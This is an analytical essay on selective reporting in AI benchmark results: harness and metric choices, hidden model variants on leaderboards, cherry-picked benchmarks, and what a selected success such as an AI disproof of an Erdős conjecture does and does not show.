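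The public DeepSWE leaderboard controls for this. As Epoch AI explains, every model on it uses the same harness and attempts each task four times. The score is the share of individual attempts that pass, with timeouts counted as failures. Each level of reasoning effort has its own entry.

Meta's score was not on that leaderboard. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Meta ran its own model with the same harness at maximum effort, a setting not yet available to users, and took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard. It gave no margin of error. OpenAI reported the highest score "at any effort", so it chose the best of several settings after seeing the results. The gap between Muse Spark and Astra is 1.3 points, or about one and a half tasks out of 113. If the tasks were a random sample of programming work, a score near 75% would have a standard deviation of about four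 points from the choice of tasks alone. Some of that variation cancels out when models do the same tasks, but the lead is still too small to show that Muse Spark is better.

One way to find out whether two companies' tables are comparable is to look for a model that appears in both. The published scores for the same models sometimes differ a great deal:

| Benchmark and model | Published scores |
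|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% (Anthropic and OpenAI), 50.3% (Meta) |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% (OpenAI), 19.6% (Anthropic), 46.7% (Meta) |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% (Anthropic and Google), 70.2% (OpenAI), 68.3% (Meta) |

AutomationBench tests whether models can carry out business workflows. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra, but the two companies' scores don't seem comparable. Meta's score is nearly twice OpenAI's for Opus 5 and more than twice OpenAI's for Sol. Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while Astra is far ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's, which suggests, if anything, that Astra is better than Muse Spark at these tasks.

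The check can give false reassurance when companies copy their rivals' scores. Opus 5 has almost the same DeepSWE score in Meta's table (74.0%) as in OpenAI's (73.7%). Meta took its figure from the public leaderboard. If OpenAI did too, the agreement is no evidence of how either company ran its own model.

Footnotes sometimes explain a difference in scores. OpenAI says in its notes that it tested on a part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, and that Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. Nobody has published a similar explanation for the much larger gap on AutomationBench in these tables. Marie thinks the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring must differ, since gaps that large are unlikely to come from the models alone.

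Safety settings are also test conditions. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, TechSpot reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for the more permissive Mythos. OpenAI's Astra, at 57.9%, beats Fable but not Mythos. OpenAI's comparison table uses the Fable score for this benchmark, but for two others it lists Mythos scores in the Fable columns and says so in a footnote.

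Changing the limit on the number of turns can double a score. On OpenAI's internal test of recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a sevenfold difference. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to a 300-turn limit and reports that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the table shows only the 5.5%.

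### Recomputing the result under every defensible rule

When several metrics and conditions are defensible, the best remedy is to compute the result under all of them and publish the whole spread. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) called this a multiverse analysis, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had earlier shown how flexible analysis produces false positives, developed a version called specification-curve analysis, which sorts the results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. The procedure works for AI scores too:

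1. List the choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as the metric, tools, time limit and harness.
2. Remove options that don't fit the claim, and give the reason for each.
3. Compute the result for every remaining combination.
4. Sort the results and show them all, with the headline result marked.
5. Find out which choices change the conclusion.

Suppose Erratic's developer wants to announce that it beats Steady. The invented runs offer five metrics and two tool conditions, which makes ten combinations.

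| Metric | Tools | Erratic's lead over Steady, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five | No | −40 |
| All five | Yes | −30 |
| More than half | No | −20 |
| One attempt | No | −8 |
| One attempt | Yes | −2 |
| More than half | Yes | 0 |
| Most common answer | No | +10 |
| Most common answer | Yes | +10 |
| Any of five | Yes | +20 |
| Any of five | No | +40 |

Erratic leads in four combinations, Steady leads in five, and they tie in one. Adding or removing tools never switches the lead from one model to the other, so the argument is about the metric. Erratic wins when the user can try several times and can pick out the right answer, and a fair headline would include that condition.

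The four out of ten doesn't mean there is a 40% probability that Erratic is better, because all ten results come from the same 200 attempts and anyone could change the proportion by adding more metrics of one kind. Step 2 therefore matters a lot. For example, if nobody can check the answers, the two any-of-five rows should be removed.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 12 scores for the same model, using two harnesses at six levels of effort each. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

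The spread shows that the harness matters far more than effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the best run with the standard harness, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. OpenAI's announcement gave only the 99.9% score, next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote mentions the harness but doesn't specify which one Opus 5 used.

The same approach can show that a ranking depends on the answer key. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) studied systems that extract relationships between people, places and other things from documents. They kept every prediction fixed and replaced only the answer key with a corrected version. One system's clear lead on their chosen measure became a slight deficit, too small to distinguish from a tie. Across all their comparisons, 10 of the 13 reversals came from how the threshold for accepting a prediction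 was set.

They recommend declaring a tie whenever defensible settings disagree. In their tests on machine translation, this rule caught every reversal, but there was a real difference in at least two thirds of the ties it declared. A multiverse analysis is therefore better at exposing a fragile claim than at finding the best model.

Outsiders can do some of this work when developers publish results for individual tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* provides more than 36,000 such results for 68 systems, so anyone can rescore them under another rule. When a full analysis is too much work, a developer can at least report the range of scores. The leaderboard in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* ranks models by their average over five trials and also shows each model's best and worst trial.

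### Arguing for a metric before seeing the scores

A developer often has good reason to leave out a metric, because some metrics are worse than others and publishing them only confuses people. For example, nobody should judge a payment system by whether one of its five attempts sends the right amount. But a developer's argument for a metric is much more convincing if the developer makes it before knowing which model scores best on that metric.

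A paper should justify its metric, threshold and test conditions by how people will use the system. If a programmer will run the code against reliable tests and can make four attempts, pass@4 is the right metric. If a company will send the model's replies to customers unread, the metric should be single-attempt accuracy, with a threshold based on how much harm each mistake would do. The tools and time limit in the test should also match what users will have.

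When the intended use doesn't determine which metric to choose, past data can help. A developer could score last year's models on each candidate metric, see which metric best predicts how often users accepted the models' work, and then apply that metric to the new model. A simpler test is to ask whether the developer would still defend the metric if a rival scored highest on it.

A reasonable argument of this kind supports each ARC-AGI-3 harness. ARC Prize argues that its standard harness treats all companies' models alike and that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. The other harness measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what customers get.

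OpenAI argued for that second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company. Because the argument came after Sol's scores, a sceptic could fairly ask whether OpenAI would have looked for better settings if the scores had been high. The argument is more persuasive for Astra because it was public before Astra's scores came out in September, although OpenAI may have tested Astra privately before July. ARC Prize has since decided to report both harnesses on its leaderboard and label each one.

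## Checking which benchmarks and which model versions were shown

A developer can report a benchmark score under every defensible scoring rule and still mislead readers by choosing which benchmarks to include in its announcement and which version of its model to test. Readers can often notice a missing benchmark, since most are public and rivals report scores on them, but they can rarely notice a missing model version, because the developer may be the only one who knows it existed.

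### Different tasks, different winners

SuperGLUE is a suite of eight language tasks that was a standard test around 2020. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked more than 55 models by their average score on every possible selection of these tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and those 70 selections produced nearly 60 different top threes.

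By choosing the right four tasks, the developer of any of the six possible winners could have put its own model first among the 55, but a developer with a mediocre model could not have.

The same team looked at Long Range Arena, a suite for models that handle very long inputs. The model with the best overall average did not come first on any single task. Four other models took the first places between them, so each of their developers could truthfully have announced a win. The overall winner changed in two of the four cases where the team left out one task. On a suite of image tasks, each of the three categories (ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and the structure of scenes) had a different winner.

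A standard suite limits this freedom, because people notice when a developer skips part of it. But the suite may favour one kind of model. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, involve matching two or more pieces of text. That suits Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Another equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop a different type.

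It can also be hard to tell what a benchmark covers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions, which a language model sorted by subject and skill. About 65% of the English questions fell outside the subjects their benchmark was supposed to cover. Even benchmarks of general ability differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU but about a quarter of the questions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

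BenchHub tested 15 open models on sets of 1,000 questions to see how much the mix of questions matters. It drew 100 sets in each of four ways: at random, stratified by subject, in the proportions of a benchmark called MixEval, and in the proportions of Chatbot Arena. A model's accuracy varied with the mix by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean.

Changing the mix affected some models' scores more than others, which can change their ranking. An equal change for every model would leave the ranking the same, although it could still move a model across a threshold such as 80%. For each model, the team compared its ranks under each pair of mixes, for a total of 90 comparisons per language. The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of these comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. With 100 sets per mix, a test can detect a shift of less than one place, so these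 percentages show that the mix often affects rank, but not that the effect is large. Changing the subject has a clearer effect. When it changed from science to art and sports, 29.5% of pairs of models swapped places.

An outsider can look for missing benchmarks by comparing an announcement with the developer's previous one and with those of its rivals. Some omissions are innocent, because developers drop a benchmark when all the leading models score close to 100% on it or when someone finds errors in its answers. An omission is more suspicious if the developer reported the benchmark last time and rivals still do. If the model is public, independent testers may already have run the missing benchmark, and their score will show whether the omission hid a weak result.

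### A different version for each benchmark

A developer can also choose which model version to show on each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

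Reporting the best version's score separately for each benchmark inflates scores more than choosing one version for all of them. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions on five benchmarks, and the luck in every score is independent. If it picks the version with the best average and reports that version's five scores, each score will be about 0.7 standard deviations too high on average, since good luck on one benchmark tends to offset bad luck on another. If it picks the best version separately for each benchmark, each score will be 1.54 standard deviations too high on average. No single version earned all five of those scores, so nobody can use a model that performs as reported.

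### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-documented case of hidden variants, meaning versions that a developer tested privately and did not report, comes from Chatbot Arena. Its ranking works as follows:

1. A user types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it.
2. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie.
3. The site collects the votes from many such "battles" and finds the set of scores that best explains them.

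The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two models' scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 20 points raises it to about 53%. The method accounts for the strength of opponents, so a model doesn't have to meet every rival. If one model usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will score above the third even if those two have never met.

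The calculation assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of what people think of each model. This assumption fails if a developer enters several versions and publishes only the one that did best.

### Meta's 27 private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies were doing this on a large scale. Between January and March 2025, the team collected about 5,800 battles from the site and used them to trace anonymous models to their makers. They counted ten private models from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's in the month before it launched Llama 4. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew they could test this way.

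Rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard were already a possible sign of private testing. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could develop and test two leading models within a week without trying several at once.

Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the team then simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score. The paper's summary puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text puts it at about 50 points from 20. These results can't both be true of the same simulation, because trying more versions can't lower the expected highest score.

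Either gain requires the versions to differ a good deal. Their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for 10 versions to produce a 100-point gain, and about 27 points for 20 versions to produce a 50-point gain.

In March 2025 the team also ran a live experiment, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the site's operators they were the same. It also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both former candidates for release.

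| What the team entered | Scores | Gap | Other models ranked between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1,069 and 1,052 | 17 points | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1,097 and 1,059 | 38 points | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies can only be due to chance, and its size is ordinary. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one of the two larger versions to the other.

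These margins also indicate how much Meta could have gained from luck alone. With a standard deviation of 11 points, the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. That is enough to pass several rivals where scores are close, but a gain of 100 points would have to come mostly from real differences between the versions.

When the paper appeared, LMArena, which runs the site, similarly objected that the simulation treated real differences between models as a statistical distortion. It also said that a developer who tested many models had not treated others unfairly, because any developer was free to submit more. The objection about the simulation is valid but limited. If a company tries 27 versions and releases the one that people like best, people do get a better-liked model, and any luck in its score will fade as new votes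 come in.

But this defence works only if the company releases the version that earned the score. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not guarantee this. Llama 4 had caused a dispute because the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. LMArena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made this clearer, and that it would update its own policies to prevent similar confusion.

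Unequal testing can also rank a company above a rival with better models. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer with slightly weaker models overtook one with slightly stronger models because it could pick the best of several versions while its rival submitted only one. The winning version was good, but the ranking did not show which company generally made better models.

Private versions also give a developer more data, because it can collect the prompts that users send to its models on the site. The team raised its share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three versions instead of one. When it increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain comes from training towards a test, and a developer with many private versions can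 also benefit from selecting which one to show.

### How many hidden versions a lead can withstand

Meta's count became known only because outsiders happened to be collecting data that month. Usually nobody outside a company knows how many versions it tried, so nobody can calculate the right correction. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden versions there could have been before the published lead stopped being convincing.

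The idea goes back to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who worried in 1979 that journals were full of significant results while the failures stayed in researchers' file drawers. He couldn't count the failures, so he calculated how many it would take to cancel out the published evidence. Suppose ten published studies have an average z-score (a result divided by its standard error) of 1.5. Their combined z-score is the sum, 15, divided by the square root of the number of studies, which gives 4.7. Each hidden study that found nothing adds zero to the sum and one to the number of studies. With 73 hidden studies, the combined score falls to 15/√83, or about 1.65, which is roughly the usual threshold for a one-sided test. If 73 hidden failures seem implausible, the published finding is fairly safe.

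Yang and Chen had to change Rosenthal's calculation in two ways. First, they had to model how hidden versions give a developer more chances at a high maximum score, rather than how hidden studies dilute an average. Second, they had to account for the correlation between related versions' scores, which reduces the gain from choosing among them. Nobody outside the developer knows how similar the versions are, so the result is a curve that gives the number of versions for each assumed degree of similarity.

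The method has five steps:

1. Take a model's published lead over a particular rival from another developer, and divide it by its standard error to get z.
2. Assume the worst case in which the claim is still false, which is that every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival. Weaker versions would be less likely to produce a lucky lead.
3. Assume a minimum correlation between the scores of any two hidden versions.
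4. Calculate the chance that the best of k such versions would show a lead of at least z, and find the largest k for which this chance is no more than 5%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other correlations, and plot the results.

Step 4 needs the correlation between the leads, which differs from the correlation between the scores. All the leads are measured against the same rival, so if the rival had an unlucky day, every version's lead grows. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' scores and β is the correlation between a version's score and the rival's, the correlation between two leads is

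r = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (2(1 − β))

Even if all the scores are independent, so that ρ and β are both zero, the leads have a correlation of 0.5. The chance in step 4 is then

chance = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is the luck that all the leads share, and it follows a standard bell curve. Φ(x) is the probability that a value from that curve falls below x. For any given H, the Φ term is the chance that one version's lead stays below z, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k leads do. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one lead reaches z, which is then averaged over all values of H.

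### One reading of the curve

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked publicly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. In its first version, the top model's lead over its closest rival from another developer had a z-score of 2.61. If the developer had tested only that model, a lead this large would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time, so the evidence would be strong.

Allowing for hidden versions changes this. The middle column below assumes that the estimated standard error and correlation with the rival are correct. The last column allows for errors in both, because a developer that picks the luckiest version may also pick one for which these estimates are too favourable.

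| Lowest correlation between any two versions | Hidden versions the lead withstands, estimates at face value | With an allowance for errors in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

Reading the table requires an assumption about how similar the hidden versions were. If every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would still be convincing with up to 17 versions, or eight under the stricter allowance, but not with 27, the number Meta tried on Chatbot Arena. A critic who suspects that the developer tried 20 versions and a defender who believes it tried five can therefore both accept the calculation and agree that the actual number would settle their argument.

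The lead would withstand 27 versions only if the minimum correlation between them were at least 0.69 at face value, or 0.85 with the allowance. Yang and Chen measured 12 public families on this leaderboard's score, and the least similar pair in each had a correlation between 0.57 and 0.79, all below 0.85. A company's private versions might be more alike than these.

The calculation uses the least similar pair because an average can hide an outlier. If a developer tests nineteen near-copies and one unusual version, the average correlation is high, but the unusual version still gives the developer a second real chance at a lucky score.

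Treating whole subjects as the unit of chance variation raises the correlation between versions, but also their correlation with the rival. When Yang and Chen redid the calculation this way, the correlation needed for the top model's claim to withstand 27 versions rose from 0.69 to 0.86, which made the claim harder to defend.

On Chatbot Arena, each version gets its votes from separate battles, so versions share little luck. Yang and Chen estimated that the correlations there between models from the same developer are close to zero. The same number of hidden versions therefore requires a larger correction on Chatbot Arena than on a benchmark where every version answers the same questions.

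The method assumes that the developer chose from a fixed set of versions, so the calculation doesn't hold if the developer used leaderboard scores to design the next version. A lead that passes is evidence that at least one of the developer's versions beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one. Failing means only that luck and selection could explain the lead, which may still be real.

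### Most close ranks had no support to begin with

On the same leaderboard, Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 claims that a model is better than the next one down from another developer. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one model. The median z was 0.17, below the 1.645 needed. Two equally good models would show a lead at least that large in the stated direction 43% of the time.

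Hidden versions could therefore affect only the other three claims. The third-ranked model's lead was no longer supported if the developer had tried three or more versions. Support for the top model's lead depended on the assumed number of versions and their similarity, as in the table. The second-ranked model had a z of 3.26, but its rival was so similar to it that the curve could not be calculated at a correlation of 0.56. A cruder correction still supported the second-ranked model's lead with 27 versions. This correction multiplies the chance of a lucky lead by the number of versions and needs no assumption about their similarity.

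Organisations commonly tried several versions on this leaderboard. Its public records list 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and about 3% of the organisations submitted at least 27. These records don't show how many versions an organisation tested privately or chose among for a particular release.

The leaderboard is best read as separating strong models from weak ones, because it does not reliably order those next to each other. All 391 unsupported claims compare neighbouring models, which typically differ by 0.17 standard errors. These small gaps add up, so two models about ten places apart would, very roughly, differ by enough to support ranking one above the other.

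### Whether reported benchmarks flatter models in general

If developers choose flattering benchmarks, models should look better on the benchmarks developers report than on the ones they don't. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no statistically significant difference.

Their method puts all models and benchmarks on one scale, even when two models have never taken the same test. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a:

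expected score = S(a × (C − D))

S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises as the model improves. The team fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

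To test for selective reporting, the team divided benchmarks into two groups. The first had nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score, and the second had ten on which none of them had. The team used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. They then estimated every model's capability from each group separately. The two fits shared one benchmark to put their estimates on the same scale, and the team repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

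Models averaged 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. The team then split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often a gap this large would appear by chance. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random splits produced such gaps fairly often.

With only 19 benchmarks, this test could also easily have missed a real effect. Ho and colleagues do not report its statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size, but their p-values allow a rough estimate. If random splits produce a gap of 0.12 about 22% of the time, the gap would have to be around 0.2 to 0.26 units, or roughly four to six months of progress, to count as significant. If the true gap were 0.12, the test would have detected it only about one time in five.

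The definition of "reported" also makes selection harder to detect. A benchmark counts as reported if any of the eight developers has ever published a score on it. If OpenAI reports a benchmark and Anthropic leaves it out because its model did badly, the benchmark still goes in the reported group for both. The test can therefore pick up a tendency of the whole industry to favour certain benchmarks, but it is poorly suited to catching one company that hides its own bad results. Nor does it address hidden versions. (Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work, and two of the five authors worked there.)

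The finding is compatible with those of Yang and Chen and of Singh and colleagues because it concerns a different kind of claim. The Rosetta Stone scale measures broad ability over years, and only heavy selection of benchmarks would affect it much. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the model 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before. A reader who wants to know whether AI has improved since 2023 doesn't need to worry much about which benchmarks developers chose.

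Claims about who is ahead are much easier to overturn. The ten best models in the study lay within about 0.2 units of one another, so a bias of 0.12 that helped only one developer could reorder them without the test detecting it. GPT-5 scored 2.65, OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 2.51 and the original GPT-4 scored 1.60. A bias of 0.12 would account for about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but most of the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

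## Deciding what a selected success still shows

One success is enough to show that a system can do something, and a correct proof stays correct however many other problems the system failed on. This is a strong reply for a company accused of announcing only its best result. A result OpenAI published in May 2026 is a fair test of this reply, because the proof is correct, the problem is famous, and the company picked it from a larger set.

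### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that diagonals count too. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit, for example, a point in the middle of the grid is one unit from 12 others, because 3² + 4² = 5². With the best spacing, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n:

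pairs in Erdős's grid ≈ n^(1 + C / log log n)

Here C is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is of the order of n^(4/3), well above the limit he conjectured.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model started from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the complex numbers a + bi with whole a and b. It replaced these numbers with number systems of increasing dimension, which contain many more elements of length one, and projected the result onto the plane. The advantage appears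 only when n is very large. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* shows a small pattern of a similar kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs, while Erdős's method gets 7,632 pairs from 1,296 points.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had put it on a list of the "Top 10 Erdős Problems" five weeks before the announcement, partly to rebut the idea that all of Erdős's questions were trivial. So mathematicians already considered the problem important before OpenAI announced its result.

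### What one success settles

The result shows that in May 2026 an AI system could settle a famous open question at a price OpenAI was willing to pay, no matter how many other problems the company tried. The number of failures also doesn't affect the result's value to mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, related techniques solved other important problems within days, and Bloom and three colleagues later used them to disprove one version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

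An existence claim can fail for reasons unrelated to selection. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he and a friend believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, as Quanta Magazine recounts, another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. One case is enough to support an existence claim, but somebody has to check whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work people did.

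The disproof is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI said it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but didn't say how many. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, warned that the result doesn't show all the times AI has produced a wrong proof. OpenAI also published a chart of how often its models solve this one problem, and Understanding AI reads it as about half the time at the largest budget. That rate shows the solution wasn't a fluke. But OpenAI measured it on this problem because the model had already solved it, so it can't be used to estimate the success rate on other problems.

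The disproof also doesn't settle what else the model can do. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were nearly finished. The next morning he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could more easily imagine a computer doing that by trying many things and getting lucky, though he said he didn't know it had happened that way. In the same paper by Alon and colleagues, Bloom writes that a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to disprove what Erdős believed, have faith that the old construction could be generalised, and know class field theory, a branch of number theory, well. Few people meet all four conditions, but a model can if it has broad knowledge and can keep trying approaches indefinitely. The disproof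 is therefore good evidence about problems that can be solved with an unlikely combination of known tools, but weaker evidence about problems that need new theory. Daniel Litt wrote in the same paper that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry.

The proof is even weaker evidence of ability in other subjects. OpenAI wrote that the abilities behind it would also be useful in biology, materials science, engineering and medicine. That may be true, but progress is uneven even between neighbouring technical fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and has separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

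The date of a first success is also a poor guide to how fast ability is growing, because it depends on when somebody tried. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could disprove the conjecture if given a small hint, as Understanding AI reported. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that reached the central idea of the solution after 15 rounds of exploration. So the ability may have been available for some time before May. But these later attempts had an advantage, because everyone knew by then that the problem was worth trying. Even a hint as short as "look for a counterexample" could help a great deal, since Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, had never thought of trying to disprove it.

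### The same kind of problem, with the failures counted

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom measured how often AI systems solve problems of this sort. Bloom chose the benchmark's 68 open conjectures for their interest and apparent difficulty. Five models each attempted every conjecture once within the default budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and the other four resolved none.

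They then gave Astra further attempts, with varying budgets and settings. Across all its attempts, it did as follows:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 |

Someone who heard only about No. 74 and asked for repeats would have seen a perfect record and none of the 172 failures, which is an example of difficulty selection in real data. Increasing the total spending to more than $220,000, about 11 times the cost of the single pass, raised the number of conjectures resolved at least once only from two to five.

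The five also bear on Gowers's relief. Three of them are proofs, and only two are counterexamples. One of the three settles the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about which trees a graph must contain, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call surprisingly short and elegant. Anyone who had concluded in May that AI could find counterexamples but not important proofs would have been wrong within months. (Gowers hadn't concluded that. He bet that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve many problems that were hard to explain away.)

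### Whether early successes foretell general ones

A defender of milestone claims can also reply that a selected success today shows what ordinary performance will be later. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 support this. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of mostly private mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score rose from about 5% at the launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

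The intermediate scores are a better test of the reply than the two endpoints. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%). Before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, the best score by a single model was 19%, but models had together solved 13 problems (27%) at least once. Those 13 were selected successes, since one lucky run by any model was enough to put a problem on the list. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13, plus four of the 35 that no model had solved before. Its own score was 31%, and the pooled total rose to 35%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro set the next record, 38%.

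In both steps, the pooled successes of the older models predicted the next record better than the best single score did. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 85% of the problems that older models had solved and only 11% of the rest, so the older successes also identified the easier problems. A selected success therefore seems to be a decent forecast for the same task and for tasks only slightly harder. However, two steps on one benchmark are weak evidence for a rule, and the pooled total did not indicate that a model would solve nearly everything about six months later.

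Forecasters also expected the early successes to spread but underestimated how far they would. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a prediction market on the best result by the end of 2026. In one snapshot, traders put the chance of a score of at least 60% at 73%, but the chance of a score of 90% or more at only 4%.

Part of the rise came from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all scores went up. These changes can't explain most of the rise. Even if an early model that solved three of the original 48 problems had in fact been right about all 12 that needed correction, and had failed all seven that were removed, its corrected score would be 15 out of 41, or 37%. Leakage is also an unlikely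 explanation, at least for the earlier records. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those, compared with 55% of the 20 it could not have seen.

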